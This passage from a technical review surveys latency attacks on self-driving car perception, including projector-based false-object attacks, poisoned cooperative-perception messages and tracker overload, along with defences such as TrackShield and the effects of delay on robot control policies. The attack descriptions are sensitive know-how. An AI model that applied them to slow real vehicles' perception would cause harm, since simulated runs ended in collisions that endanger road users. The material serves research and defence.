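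With M tracks and N detections, the tracker scores M × N pairs. Finding the best set of matches can take time proportional to the cube of the larger of M and N. False detections increase N immediately, and the tracks they start increase M in later frames.

Suppose a car normally detects 20 objects and has 20 tracks, giving 400 detection-track pairs per frame. An attacker adds 200 false detections per frame, placed so that they match no existing track. If the tracker keeps each false track for 30 frames, the number of false tracks approaches 6,000, and the number of pairs per frame rises to about 1.3 million. When the attack stops, the last false tracks remain for another 30 frames, or 3 seconds at ten frames a second.

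A tracker's memory usually protects it against a faulty detector. The survey cites earlier work in which an attacker might have to fool the detector more than 98% of the time to change the tracking result. But the memory also preserves false objects, which makes the tracker vulnerable to overload.

*SlowTrack* (2023), a white-box attack that alters the image data, was the first to exploit this throughout a camera pipeline. On average, it made tracking 453.8 times slower and the whole camera pipeline 28.4 times slower, which was 2.9 times the slowdown from earlier attacks. In simulated drives with Baidu's Apollo driving software, the car crashed about 95% of the time, compared with about 30% under the earlier attacks.

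A later test ran one detector and tracker on a Jetson AGX Orin, which is more powerful than the NX. The attack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.9 ms. This 43-fold slowdown is much smaller than the factor of 453.8 but enough to miss a 100 ms deadline. A standard tracking accuracy score also fell from 57 to 1. If the simulated car received tracks this poor, the 95% crash rate reflects wrong as well as late information.

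### Attacks with a projector

Altering image data requires access to the connection between the camera and the detector. A physical attack changes what the camera sees, so it needs no access to the car's computer.

An early attempt, Daedalus, used printed patches. Muller and colleagues describe a patch 21.5 cm wide that had to be within 1.8 m of the camera. Each patch took 22 to 39 minutes to compute and worked for only one scene. The longest delay the patches caused was 0.03 seconds.

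*SlowPerception* (2024) caused much longer delays by using a projector to display a pattern that created many false objects. The researchers filmed the pattern from the viewpoint of a car as it drove, slowed down and turned, then ran perception software on the videos. On average, the latency was 2.5 seconds and there were 1,918 tracks. The tracker accounted for 99% of the latency and NMS for 1%. With BoostTrack+, a newer tracker, the latency was consistently above 3 seconds. In a separate driving simulation, 97% of runs ended in a collision.

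DetStorm, the attack by Muller and colleagues, adapts to a changing scene. The attacker's camera records the surroundings, and software divides the picture into zones such as road, cars and buildings. The software leaves out surfaces that a projector cannot alter, such as the sky, and combines patterns prepared in advance for the other zones. In most experiments, the attacker knew which detector the victim used but did not need to know the NMS method or the tracker.

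DetStorm increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average, to about six times the normal number. The longest perception delay it caused in real-world experiments was 8.1 seconds. In simulations with Autoware, much shorter delays, from 0.27 seconds upwards, led to collisions. A car at 20 m/s travels 5.4 m in 0.27 seconds.

Other light, especially bright sunshine, would probably weaken the projected pattern. The attacker also has to keep the pattern in the car's view for several frames. An attack is therefore harder on a fast car in daylight than on a slow car at dusk.

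### Messages from another car

LiDAR perception has similar weaknesses, but they are harder to exploit. A LiDAR detector first sorts the measured points into a grid. Attackers use gradients to improve an altered image, but this method fails at the sorting step, because a small movement usually leaves a point in the same cell and otherwise switches it abruptly to another. SlowLiDAR, published by Liu, Wu and colleagues in 2023, replaced the step with smooth approximations while searching for harmful changes. The attack slowed six LiDAR detection pipelines with changes that were hard to notice. The experiments altered the point data digitally, so they did not show that an attacker could create the same points with a real laser.

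Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CP-FREEZER*, avoided the sorting step by attacking *cooperative perception*, in which connected cars share sensor data to see around obstacles. In the common design, each car sends a compact map of features its network has extracted. The receiving car combines the maps, detects objects in the result and runs NMS. An attacker who controls one car can alter the map it sends so that the receiver finds many false boxes.

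Jamming these messages would only force the receiving car to rely on its own sensors, but an altered map arrives normally and takes up the car's computing time.

The attacker has to prepare the message before seeing the receiver's current map, so CP-Freezer takes the receiver's previous map and shifts it to match the car's movement since then. On the fastest graphics processor tested, the Where2comm system's latency increased by 48 times its normal value with this correction and by 0.7 times without it.

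Wang and colleagues tested four cooperative systems on recorded data from a driving simulator. They replayed the data on a test vehicle's computer, which has an RTX 2080 Super graphics processor, and on a much faster RTX 4090. They counted an attack as successful if processing a frame took more than 1.5 seconds.

| System | Normal time, vehicle computer | Attacked, vehicle computer | Frames over 1.5 s | Attacked, RTX 4090 | Frames over 1.5 s |
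|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.04 s | 2.98 s | 99.6% | 1.29 s | 1.1% |
| CoAlign | 0.05 s | 4.08 s | 100% | 1.73 s | 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 0.04 s | 1.01 s | 15.3% | 0.48 s | 0% |
| Where2comm | 0.05 s | 2.25 s | 96.9% | 1.04 s | 0.6% |

The paper's headline result, more than 3 seconds per frame with 100% success, applies only to CoAlign on the vehicle computer. On the faster processor, the other three systems stayed below 1.5 seconds in almost every frame. Their average times were still far above a 100 ms deadline, so how serious the attack appears depends largely on the threshold chosen.

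The number of false boxes alone is a poor guide to the delay. AttFusion had an average of only about 1,240 candidates under attack, compared with 24,000 in the Overload experiment. If NMS compared every pair, each comparison took about 4 µs in AttFusion and less than a nanosecond in Overload. AttFusion compares rotated boxes in three dimensions, which is more work, and its code may also have been less efficient.

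The experiment used a real vehicle's computer but not a moving vehicle or a real radio link. Wang and colleagues report that the attack takes ten optimization steps and that the attacker's computer needs 50 ms per iteration. If each step counts as one iteration, preparing a message takes half a second, during which both cars would have captured several new frames. The attacker must also know which system the receiver uses. However, a single compromised car could slow several others, and one existing defence against false messages made the delay about nine times longer because it runs perception repeatedly.

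### Detectors that no longer need NMS

Newer detectors avoid NMS. They are trained to produce one box per object, so there are few duplicates to remove. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 always evaluate 8,400 possible boxes for an image of the usual size, and RT-DETR always evaluates 300, so the network does the same amount of work however many objects it reports.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, tested whether this makes perception safe from latency attacks. Their attack makes the detector report false objects spread across the image, and the tracker has to process each one. They trained one universal perturbation for each detector and strength, then applied it to 593 frames of recorded driving not used in training. They measured all timings on a Jetson AGX Orin.

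The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal. The table shows how much the combined time for detection and tracking increased, and how many frames missed a 33 ms deadline. The weaker attack changes each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, which is hard to see. The stronger one allows changes of up to 32 levels and is a stress test.

| Detector | Tracker | 8 levels | 32 levels |
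|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47×, no misses | 6.90×, 62% missed |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11×, no misses | 13.54×, all missed |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18×, no misses | 3.10×, no misses |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37×, no misses | 5.09×, 72% missed |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09×, no misses | 1.90×, 26% missed |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11×, no misses | 2.19×, 78% missed |

Removing NMS therefore moves the weakness to the tracker, but an attack that is hard to see did little harm to these combinations. A third tracker, BoT-SORT, behaved differently because it first corrects for the camera's movement, which takes a long time whatever the image contains. With YOLOv10 and the 8-level attack, the pipeline slowed by a factor of only 1.14, but 12% of frames missed the deadline. With the 4-level attack, which barely affected speed, 7% missed it.

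The attack slowed tracking more in crowded scenes, where the car had more real objects to follow. On the busiest of four test drives, it slowed tracking by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5, depending on the detector, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 on the quietest.

Many of the false objects were chairs, umbrellas and other things that do not matter to a driver. A car that ignored such classes before tracking would avoid part of the extra work, though an attacker might produce false cars and pedestrians instead. If the detector and tracker ran in parallel on successive frames, a slower tracker would not reduce the frame rate until it took longer than the detector. Beyond that point, any further tracking delay would add fully to the time per frame.

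### What the attacker needs

The attacks require very different kinds of access, which affects how likely they are more than the size of the delay does.

| Attack | Access | Delivery | Where researchers measured the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | Image data and knowledge of the detector | Digital | Tests of the model alone |
| Overload | Image data and knowledge of the detector | Digital | Jetson NX and other graphics processors |
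| SlowLiDAR | Point data and knowledge of the detector | Digital | Tests of the models alone |
| SlowTrack | Image data and knowledge of the pipeline | Digital | Driving simulation, later a Jetson AGX Orin |
| SlowPerception | A projector with a view of the scene | Physical | Video from a moving car, plus driving simulation |
| DetStorm | A camera, a projector and usually knowledge of the detector | Physical | Several computers, including a vehicle's, plus driving simulation |
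| Bit flips | A malicious program on the victim's computer and knowledge of the detector | Changed memory | Computer hardware |
| CP-Freezer | Control of a connected car and knowledge of the perception system | Digital, by radio message | A test vehicle's computer with replayed data |
| TrackFlood | Image data and knowledge of the detector | Digital | Jetson AGX Orin |

None of these experiments attacked a car in normal traffic. The collision rates come from simulations, and the most realistic timing measurements come from computers that processed recorded or projected scenes.

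An attacker who can alter every camera frame inside a car could more simply delete the frames. Altering them to slow perception is more useful if the car checks that frames arrive on time but not how long perception takes. The projector attacks and CP-Freezer do not need this access. An attacker could set up a projector beside a road or modify the software of their own connected car, and the victim's computer would do the extra work while operating as designed.

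## When a slow component becomes a system failure, and how to limit it

An attack can make one stage of perception hundreds of times slower without making the car respond late. The outcome depends on how long the stage normally takes, how much slack the system has, and what it does when a result is overdue.

### From one stage to the whole pipeline

Suppose a pipeline normally takes time T to turn a camera frame into a result, and one stage accounts for a fraction f of that time. An attack makes this stage A times slower and changes nothing else. The other stages still take (1 − f)T, while the attacked stage now takes AfT. The total time has therefore grown by a factor of

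1 + f(A − 1)

In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues use this formula as a first approximation. The pipeline misses a deadline D only if the new total exceeds D, which requires

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

If a pipeline normally takes 50 ms, has a 100 ms deadline and spends 6% of its time in the tracker, the tracker needs 3 ms and the other stages need 47 ms. The tracker can take up to 53 ms before the result is late, so the pipeline misses its deadline only if the tracker's slowdown factor, A, exceeds about 17.7. An attack that makes the tracker ten times slower raises the total to only 77 ms.

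If the attacked stage accounts for half of the 50 ms, slowing it by a factor of more than 3 is enough. If it accounts for 6% of a pipeline that already needs 80 ms, the factor must exceed about 5.2.

The 6% share is realistic because it would explain why SlowTrack slowed tracking by a factor of 453.8 but the whole camera pipeline by a factor of only 28.4. The estimate is rough because both figures are averages.

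The formula assumes that the stages run one after another. It also describes a typical frame, so a pipeline with a lot of jitter may miss some deadlines even well below the threshold.

### Six conditions for a system failure

Gu and colleagues list six conditions that determine whether a slow component makes the system fail. One is the *critical-path share*, f in the formula. Attackers can sometimes increase it by choosing which part of the system to target. The survey cites AESOP, an attack on a pipeline of several models. Targeting the single most vulnerable model increased the amount of arithmetic 117-fold, while targeting a whole path through the pipeline increased it 2,407-fold.

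*Headroom* is how much a stage can slow down before it reaches a built-in ceiling. YOLOv5, for example, cannot propose more than about 25,000 boxes, whatever the attacker does to the image. If the slowdown at the ceiling is below the threshold from the formula, no attack on that stage alone can make the result late. But designers often set ceilings far above normal use. In one study that the survey cites, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, many more than a typical translation needs.

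*Clipping* occurs when the system already has a cap or a timeout, which stops the delay from growing but makes the system drop frames or cut results short. When researchers tried limited buffers and similar defences against AESOP, the pipeline either processed far fewer inputs or lost 96.7% of its data.

Extra work can also accumulate from frame to frame, as it does with false tracks or in an ordinary queue. If frames arrive every 100 ms and each takes 180 ms to process under attack, the wait grows by 80 ms per frame. After two seconds, a new frame waits 1.6 seconds before processing starts, although A has not changed. A system that discards old frames avoids the queue but loses 44% of its images at these rates. For such systems, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the longest run of missed deadlines and the time to recover after the attack.

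*Sharing* means that the attack may slow down someone else's work. The survey describes GateDrain, an attack that makes small models on local devices less confident, so they pass more work to a shared cloud service. Demand on the cloud rose by a factor of 2.16, but the time within which 99% of ordinary requests finished rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived. In the simplest queueing model, delay can grow faster than demand because average response time is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. Raising u from 40% to 86% therefore makes responses more than four times slower on average.

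The last condition is how the system handles a late result. If the planner keeps using an old list of objects, the car may hit something that has moved. If the car makes a safe stop instead, the delay ends the journey but doesn't necessarily cause a collision. An attacker who only wants to stop the car then needs to cause just enough delay to trigger the safe stop.

Most attack studies report A, and some report crashes in a simulator. Few also give the stage's normal share, the deadline and the fallback policy, so readers usually can't work out what the same attack would do to another vehicle.

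### A re-test of four attacks

*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025) presents EVADE, a framework for testing whether latency attacks on non-maximum suppression (NMS) work under realistic conditions. The paper applies it to four attacks with public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and its later version, Beyond PhantomSponges. According to the survey, the tests covered 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three image sets and three defences.

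None of the four attacks transferred to other YOLO versions or model sizes. The universal patterns of Phantom Sponges and its successor also stopped working on a different set of images, even when both sets showed road scenes. All four attacks still worked after the network was converted to another file format. Overload also worked after conversion to 8-bit numbers, which manufacturers use to make networks faster.

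The researchers timed NMS on each platform with artificial sets of candidate boxes and compared the results with time budgets of 100 to 500 ms. On a GPU, the models could not produce enough candidates to exceed these budgets. On an ordinary processor, NMS could take 2 seconds with YOLOv5, which passes it up to about 25,000 candidates, but stayed below 500 ms with YOLOv8, which passes at most about 8,000. If the work grows with the square of the number of candidates, a third as many candidates need about a tenth of the work.

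Monteuuis, Chen and Petit conclude that NMS latency attacks in their current form are "just fantasy", which goes further than their evidence. They did not time every attack on every platform, so they partly inferred the hardware conclusion from the artificial candidates. They tested only YOLO detectors. They also judged the attacks by the number of boxes that leave NMS, but its running time depends mainly on the number that enter. The software keeps at most 300 boxes by default, so an image with 24,000 candidates and one with 400 could both produce 300. They left out the projector attack DetStorm because its code was not public, though they argue that it shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges.

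### Two readings of the threat

Sceptics can point out that these attacks require knowledge of the exact network, and that each new YOLO version has passed fewer candidates to NMS. Some of the most alarming results also came from tests with unusual settings. The original tests of the four attacks let NMS return up to 30,000 boxes, which Monteuuis, Chen and Petit consider unrealistic for most applications.

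On the other side of the disagreement are measured delays, such as those Chen and colleagues recorded with the Overload attack. The attack pushed a Jetson NX well past a 100 ms deadline, while three faster graphics processors needed only about 60 ms, which is consistent with EVADE. Much of the disagreement is therefore about hardware and deadlines. A processing time of 60 ms is harmless if the perception deadline is 100 ms, but too slow to process every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera.

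An attack that transfers poorly between networks can still threaten a fleet. If a manufacturer installs the same network in every car, an attacker may be able to buy one car and study its network.

EVADE also did not test the stages after NMS, where SlowTrack had most of its effect, or cooperative perception, which Wang and colleagues attacked with CP-Freezer. On present evidence, overloading NMS through a single camera is a minor threat to a car with a recent detector and a fast GPU, but a more plausible one to a small robot with a slow computer and a tight deadline. The attacks on tracking and cooperative perception are harder to dismiss, although nobody has demonstrated them in real traffic.

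### Training the detector to resist

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, start their defence by estimating how many candidates a particular computer can handle. The result is on time if

αC²/S + βC/B < time left after the network has run

where C is the number of candidates, S is the speed at which the GPU compares boxes, B is the bandwidth between the GPU and the main processor, and α and β are constants. On small Jetson computers, the comparisons take most of the time. On desktop GPUs, moving data to and from the main processor does.

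In the earlier Jetson NX figures, the network took about 16 ms and NMS took about 200 ms with 24,000 candidates, while an ordinary image had 28 candidates. If NMS time is proportional to the square of the number of candidates, a 100 ms deadline allows roughly 15,500 candidates and a 33 ms deadline roughly 7,000.

The defence, Underload, uses *adversarial training*. The researchers repeatedly alter training images to make the detector report false objects, and correct it when it does. They found that attacks turn background into false objects more easily than they add false boxes to real objects, so the training gives more weight to the background.

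Under attack, an ordinary detector on a Jetson Orin NX processed 13 images a second (about 77 ms each). The trained detector processed 43 (about 23 ms each), fast enough for a 30-frame-per-second camera.

Adversarial training makes the detector somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, though Underload reduced accuracy less than two earlier defences did. A manufacturer also has to retrain every detector it wants to protect. The method lowers the expected number of candidates but does not cap it, so a new attack could still produce more than the computer can handle.

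### Cleaning the image first

A system can also try to remove the attacker's pattern before detection. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) resized the image and cut NMS time by 90.18% on a large YOLOv5 model under attack. Resizing probably works because the attack depends on exact pixel values.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit tried PDM-Pure, a *purifier* that uses an image-generating model to remove adversarial patterns. Under the four attacks, a small YOLOv8 model returned 152 to 300 boxes per image without the purifier and 5 with it, the same as for a purified clean image. JPEG compression worked almost as well on this model, except that 55 boxes remained under Overload. It was less reliable on a newer model, where 64 boxes remained under Daedalus.

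Without any defence, the detector returned 6 boxes for a clean image, so purification may have made it miss a real object. Purification also takes time on every frame, even without an attack. In the 50 ms example, a 20 ms purification step would reduce the slowdown that the 3 ms tracker can tolerate from 17.7 times to 11 times.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the cleaning step. When researchers let GateDrain's attacker account for cleaning, the attack defeated all twelve simple methods they tried, including JPEG compression and random resizing. That experiment used a different kind of system, but it gives reason to doubt that cleaning would stop an attacker who knows about it.

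### Limiting what enters a stage

A fixed limit applies whether or not the system detects an attack. An *admission cap* limits the number of items that enter a computationally heavy stage, so it bounds the work of that stage. An *emission cap* limits the number of results that leave the stage, so it bounds only the work of later stages.

Ultralytics, a widely used implementation of YOLO, caps the number of boxes both before and after NMS. It discards boxes with low scores, sorts the rest, passes up to 30,000 to NMS and keeps up to 300 of the results. The first cap has no effect on YOLOv5, because the model cannot propose as many as 30,000 boxes.

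Monteuuis, Chen and Petit lowered the cap on output boxes from 300 to 10, and the number of boxes output under attack fell to between 6 and 8. The software applied the cap after it had done all the comparisons, so this does not show that NMS became faster. NMS could in principle stop once it has kept enough boxes, but the common implementation does not. With 24,000 candidates and a limit of 300, stopping early would require at most 7.2 million comparisons instead of up to 288 million.

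The emission cap helps the tracker by limiting how many tracks it can hold. If at most 10 detections arrive per frame and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames, the limit is about 300. But the researchers chose 10 to match the largest number of objects in individual images from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. A busy junction may have many more cars and pedestrians, and the detector would discard those with the lowest scores.

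Capping the number of candidates that enter NMS at 1,000 would rarely affect an ordinary image. The cap should keep the detector on time under attack, but false boxes with high scores could displace real objects from the capped set. Gu and colleagues found no study that measured NMS time under attack with different caps.

Capping detections can do more harm than the attack itself. To defend against TrackFlood, Gu and colleagues limited the number of detections entering the tracker, both overall and in each part of the image. For the detector RT-DETR, the setting that reduced the slowdown to 1% admitted only 42% of the detections in ordinary frames. The hard-to-see version of the attack slowed RT-DETR and ByteTrack by only 9% and caused no missed deadlines.

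### Protecting the tracker

Even with a limit of 500 detections per frame, a tracker with a memory of 30 frames could in principle hold about 15,000 tracks. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore also puts admission caps inside the tracker.

TrackShield protects ByteTrack, which matches tracks to detections in three rounds. The first round uses high-scoring detections, the second uses lower-scoring ones, and the third handles new tracks that still need confirmation. Before each round, TrackShield admits only a fixed number of tracks and detections. These limits are based on attack-free video, and ordinary frames exceed them only about 1% of the time. In the main test, the rounds could compare at most 24 × 20, 4 × 19 and 2 × 4 pairs, or 564 in total. TrackShield discards excess detections but keeps excess tracks for later frames.

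The caps always apply, while an alarm controls two further measures. The alarm compares six quantities, such as the number of tracks and the share of detections that match a track, with their recent normal values. Because these are counts and ratios rather than times, a hot processor or a competing program does not set off the alarm. If a frame looks abnormal, TrackShield accepts at most 15 new tracks. If at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, it also deletes suspicious tracks. A track is suspicious if it meets at least two of three criteria: being very new, having few matches, and having a low confidence score.

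The table shows results under a SlowTrack attack on a Jetson AGX Orin. The deadline was 50 ms because the pipeline needed more than 33 ms even without an attack.

| Protection | Average number of tracks | Average tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,678 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Limit on new tracks, and deletion | 365 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Admission caps | 490 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
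| All measures | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The measurements imply that a frame normally took about 40 ms in total. With the admission caps alone, the average rose by 30% to about 52 ms, so most frames were slightly late. With all the measures, it rose by 15% to about 46 ms. The caps alone could have been enough for a car with a 100 ms deadline, because 99% of frames finished within 58.4 ms.

On ordinary video, TrackShield made tracking slightly less accurate and about 1 ms slower. A standard tracking accuracy score fell from 57.57 to 56.51, and the tracker missed 147 more of the 12,075 real boxes. However, the alarm needs careful tuning. At a more sensitive setting, it went off on nearly every ordinary frame, and the tracker missed 9,938 real boxes instead of 3,860.

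TrackShield kept the tracker on time under attack, but the tracker missed almost all the real boxes. Without protection, the tracker missed 8,263 of the 12,075 real boxes and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, it reported only 36 false boxes but missed 12,047 real ones.

One reason is that every new track has few matches, so TrackShield deletes it while the alarm continues. A pedestrian who steps into the road during the attack therefore never gets a lasting track. In a separate test where TrackShield spared new tracks, the tracker still missed more than 95% of the real boxes, probably in part because false detections with high scores took most of the admitted places.

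An almost empty list of objects that arrives on time may be more dangerous than a late one if the planner treats it as a clear road. The planner therefore needs the alarm as well as the list, so that the car can switch to a safe controller.

The researchers repeated the timing test on seven videos. The attack worked on six, and TrackShield made tracking 22.9 to 26.9 times faster on those. On the seventh, the attack raised the average number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2, but TrackShield cut it to 4. The researchers did not test an attacker who had adapted to the defence. Their attack had no limit on how visibly it could alter the image, so they also did not test whether a subtler attack could avoid the alarm.

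### Why local caps do not bound the total

The caps in TrackShield limit the work of matching tracks to detections, but not the other steps in tracking. One version of BoT-SORT uses *re-identification*, a neural network that compares objects by appearance. When this version was attacked, tracking took 26.65 seconds per frame without TrackShield and 10.94 seconds with it. Re-identification accounted for about 10.85 of those 10.94 seconds, because it processed every detection before the caps applied. A cap before re-identification would have limited that work too.

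A pipeline can miss its deadline even if every stage has a time cap. Suppose five stages normally take 10 ms each, and each is capped at 25 ms. If an attack pushes one stage to its cap, the total rises from 50 to 65 ms. If it pushes all five, the total is 125 ms, and the pipeline misses a 100 ms deadline although no stage has exceeded its cap. To prevent this, an engineer has to divide the 100 ms among the stages, which means stricter caps and more discarded objects in crowded scenes.

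That calculation also needs a reliable time for each stage when it runs at its cap. A limit of 564 pairs bounds the number of comparisons, but memory traffic and heat can still slow them down. Sorting the candidates before applying a cap also takes time, which grows with the number of candidates.

Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to bound an attack's effect across a whole system. They consider TrackShield the closest because its evaluation measured complete frames and missed deadlines, but its guarantee covers only the matching stage.

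A time limit on the whole pipeline would work no matter which stage was slow, provided the system could interrupt that stage. But the limit would replace a late result with a missing one, so an attacker who triggered it repeatedly could still use up the deadline misses that an (m,K) constraint allows.

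## Robots that move while their policy is still computing

A robot whose next command is late can stop and wait or continue with commands it has already computed. *Vision-language-action* (VLA) policies, large models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, make the second option practical because they plan several actions at a time.

A typical VLA policy has two parts. A vision-language model interprets the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the *action expert*, produces a *chunk*, or sequence of future actions. In many recent policies, the action expert starts with random numbers and refines them into actions, often in ten steps. The robot usually executes only part of a chunk before switching to a newer one.

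*VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5, a widely used policy, takes about 73 ms to produce one chunk on a robot's own computer. On a slow cloud server, it takes 218 ms, of which 200 ms is network delay.

### Waiting or moving on

*Action age* is the time between an observation and the execution of an action computed from it. Suppose a robot carries out one action every 50 ms, uses five actions from each chunk, and needs 100 ms to compute a chunk. If it takes a picture at 0 ms and pauses while computing, the five actions start at 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 ms, so their average age is 200 ms. Even if computation took no time, the average age would be 100 ms, because the actions would start 0 to 200 ms after the picture.

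The robot can instead compute the next chunk while it carries out the current one. When the new chunk arrives, its first two actions are already out of date, so the robot skips them and starts with the third. Wen and colleagues tested two versions of this method. *Lazy* execution starts each computation as late as possible without causing a pause, while *continuous* execution starts a new one as soon as the previous one ends. The table applies their formulas to the example.

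| Mode | Time standing still | Action age | Average age | Chunks computed per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | 100 ms in every 350 ms | 100–300 ms | 200 ms | 2.9 |
| Lazy | None | 100–300 ms | 200 ms | 4 |
| Continuous | None | 100–150 ms | 125 ms | 10 |

Lazy execution removes the pauses, but the actions are based on pictures that are just as old. The robot has also moved from where the picture showed it by the time the new actions begin, which doesn't happen when it pauses. Continuous execution uses newer pictures, but in this example it needs 3.5 times as many computations as pausing, which matters if several robots share a server.

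### When 100 ms matters

Most tests of VLA policies use stationary objects, so a slow policy just takes longer to finish. Wen and colleagues adapted four tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and made the targets move at up to 0.2 m/s. The robot drops a package into a moving basket, sets a bowl down on a moving plate, picks up a bowl from a moving cabinet, or opens a moving cabinet's drawer. They tested π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 with delays of up to 250 ms, and ran each setting 200 times.

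With π0.5 in pausing mode and targets moving at 0.1 m/s, a 100 ms delay cut the success rate for setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%. The success rate for picking up the bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost stationary, even a 200 ms delay changed the results by only a few percentage points.

The robot must set the bowl down with its centre within 3 cm of the plate's centre, whereas the basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide. During an extra 100 ms of delay, the plate moves another 1 cm, a third of the permitted error. Pausing also slows the hand, and these policies, which learned from stationary scenes, do not speed up to catch a moving target. At a delay of 200 ms, pausing reduced the hand's average speed by 34% as it approached the basket.

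Wen and colleagues combined the two effects by treating a delay as if it made the target move faster:

equivalent speed = actual speed × (1 + a × relative increase in average age + b × idle steps per action)

The constants a and b depend on the policy and the task. For π0.5 setting down the bowl, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A 100 ms delay doubles the average age from 100 to 200 ms, a relative increase of 1, and adds two idle steps for every five actions, or 0.4 per action. The plate is then as hard to hit as one moving 1 + 0.33 + 0.32 × 0.4 ≈ 1.46 times as fast without delay. For picking up the bowl, a is 0.23 and b is 0.07, so the factor is about 1.26.

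The formula predicted π0.5's success rate at delays left out of the fitting with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points. It fit GR00T N1.7 less well. Some of the constants for that policy were negative, which would mean that older pictures made a task easier. The negative values may have arisen because the policy was very sensitive to where the target started.

Moving during computation helped most where pauses had caused the drop in success. At 0.1 m/s with a 200 ms delay, lazy execution raised π0.5's success with the basket from 48.5% to 81.5%, although the actions were no fresher. GR00T N1.7 gained only two percentage points. On the plate task, continuous execution with a 50 ms delay did better than pausing execution with no delay. With the plate at 0.125 m/s, success rose from 51.5% to 70.0% because the robot updated its plan after every action instead of every fifth one.

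Pausing was occasionally better. With a 250 ms delay, lazy and continuous execution both used only the last five of the ten actions in each chunk. Success with an almost stationary basket then fell from 93% to 76%, but it was 91% with pausing, which used the first five actions. The later actions are presumably less reliable because the policy must predict further ahead.

The same researchers repeated part of the experiment on a small physical robot arm, with only five attempts per setting. When a bowl moved at 0.05 m/s and the delay was 267 ms, the arm dropped a bag into it in all five attempts with continuous execution, four with lazy execution and two with pausing.

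### A shifted camera and a late action

Delay can also be dangerous when nothing else in the scene is moving. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, tested π0.5 on ten LIBERO tasks with stationary objects. They rotated the main camera around the table by up to 60° and delayed each chunk by up to 400 ms while the simulated robot continued with its previous chunk. Each of the 20 combinations of camera angle and delay used the same 200 starting situations and random numbers, for a total of 4,000 runs.

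They counted a safety violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 N. The results table shows the share of runs with a violation.

| Camera shift | No delay | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 30° | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 17.5% |
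| 45° | 6.0% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| 60° | 21.5% | 23.0% | 28.5% | 37.5% | 58.5% |

To measure how far the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, Liu and Thapa Magar calculate

interaction = R(shift and delay) − R(shift only) − R(delay only) + R(neither)

where R is the violation rate. For 60° and 400 ms, this gives

0.585 − 0.215 − 0.080 + 0.045 = 0.335

The shift alone added 17 percentage points to the normal rate of 4.5%, and the delay alone added 3.5. Together they produced a rate of 58.5%, compared with the 25% expected if their effects were additive. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from 0.25 to 0.43, and the interaction was positive in all ten tasks.

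A 60° shift is severe even without a delay, cutting task success from 97% to 57.5%. The 45° results are therefore better evidence that disturbances with little separate effect on safety can be dangerous together. The 45° shift alone raised the violation rate to only 6% and the 400 ms delay alone to 8%, but together they raised it to 35.5%, an interaction of 0.26.

A safety threshold can produce this pattern even if the two errors only add up. Suppose the arm normally passes 5 cm from another bowl, and the shifted camera and a delay each move its path 3 cm closer. With either error alone, the arm still misses the bowl. With both, the path moves 6 cm and the arm hits it.

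Clearances differ from run to run, so an error's effect on the violation rate depends on how many runs have little clearance. Suppose the share of runs with a clearance below x cm is (x/10)², for x up to 10. If two disturbances each add 3 cm of error, either one alone causes a collision in 9% of runs, but together they cause collisions in 36%, twice the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect can be smaller than the sum once most runs already end in a collision, because few safe runs remain for the second disturbance to affect.

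The disturbances may also reinforce each other directly. As the camera shift grew, successive chunks differed more, so acting on an old chunk may have become riskier. But these differences did not identify the runs that a delay would harm. When Liu and Thapa Magar sorted the runs at each camera angle by how consistent their chunks were, a 400 ms delay raised the violation rate by 19 percentage points in the least consistent third and by 25 points in the middle third. A monitor that relied on chunk consistency alone would therefore miss many dangerous runs.

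The experiment tested one policy on one set of tasks, in a simulator with emulated delays. The delay was constant within each combination, so the results do not show the effect of jitter or occasional long stalls. The demonstrations used to adapt π0.5 to LIBERO had a fixed camera and no delay, and more varied training might reduce the interaction.

The delays are realistic. π0.5 took 221 ms per chunk on an RTX 3080, an older desktop graphics processor, and competing programs or heat could lengthen this. At 60°, the interaction was already 0.165 with a delay of 200 ms.

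### Making old observations less harmful

*Real-time chunking* deals with the jerk that can occur when a robot switches chunks. The robot will carry out some old actions before the new chunk is ready, so the policy treats those actions as fixed and generates a continuation that fits them. One version does this with extra computation at run time, while another avoids that computation by training the policy on simulated delays to continue from the fixed actions. In both versions, the new actions are still based on an old camera image.

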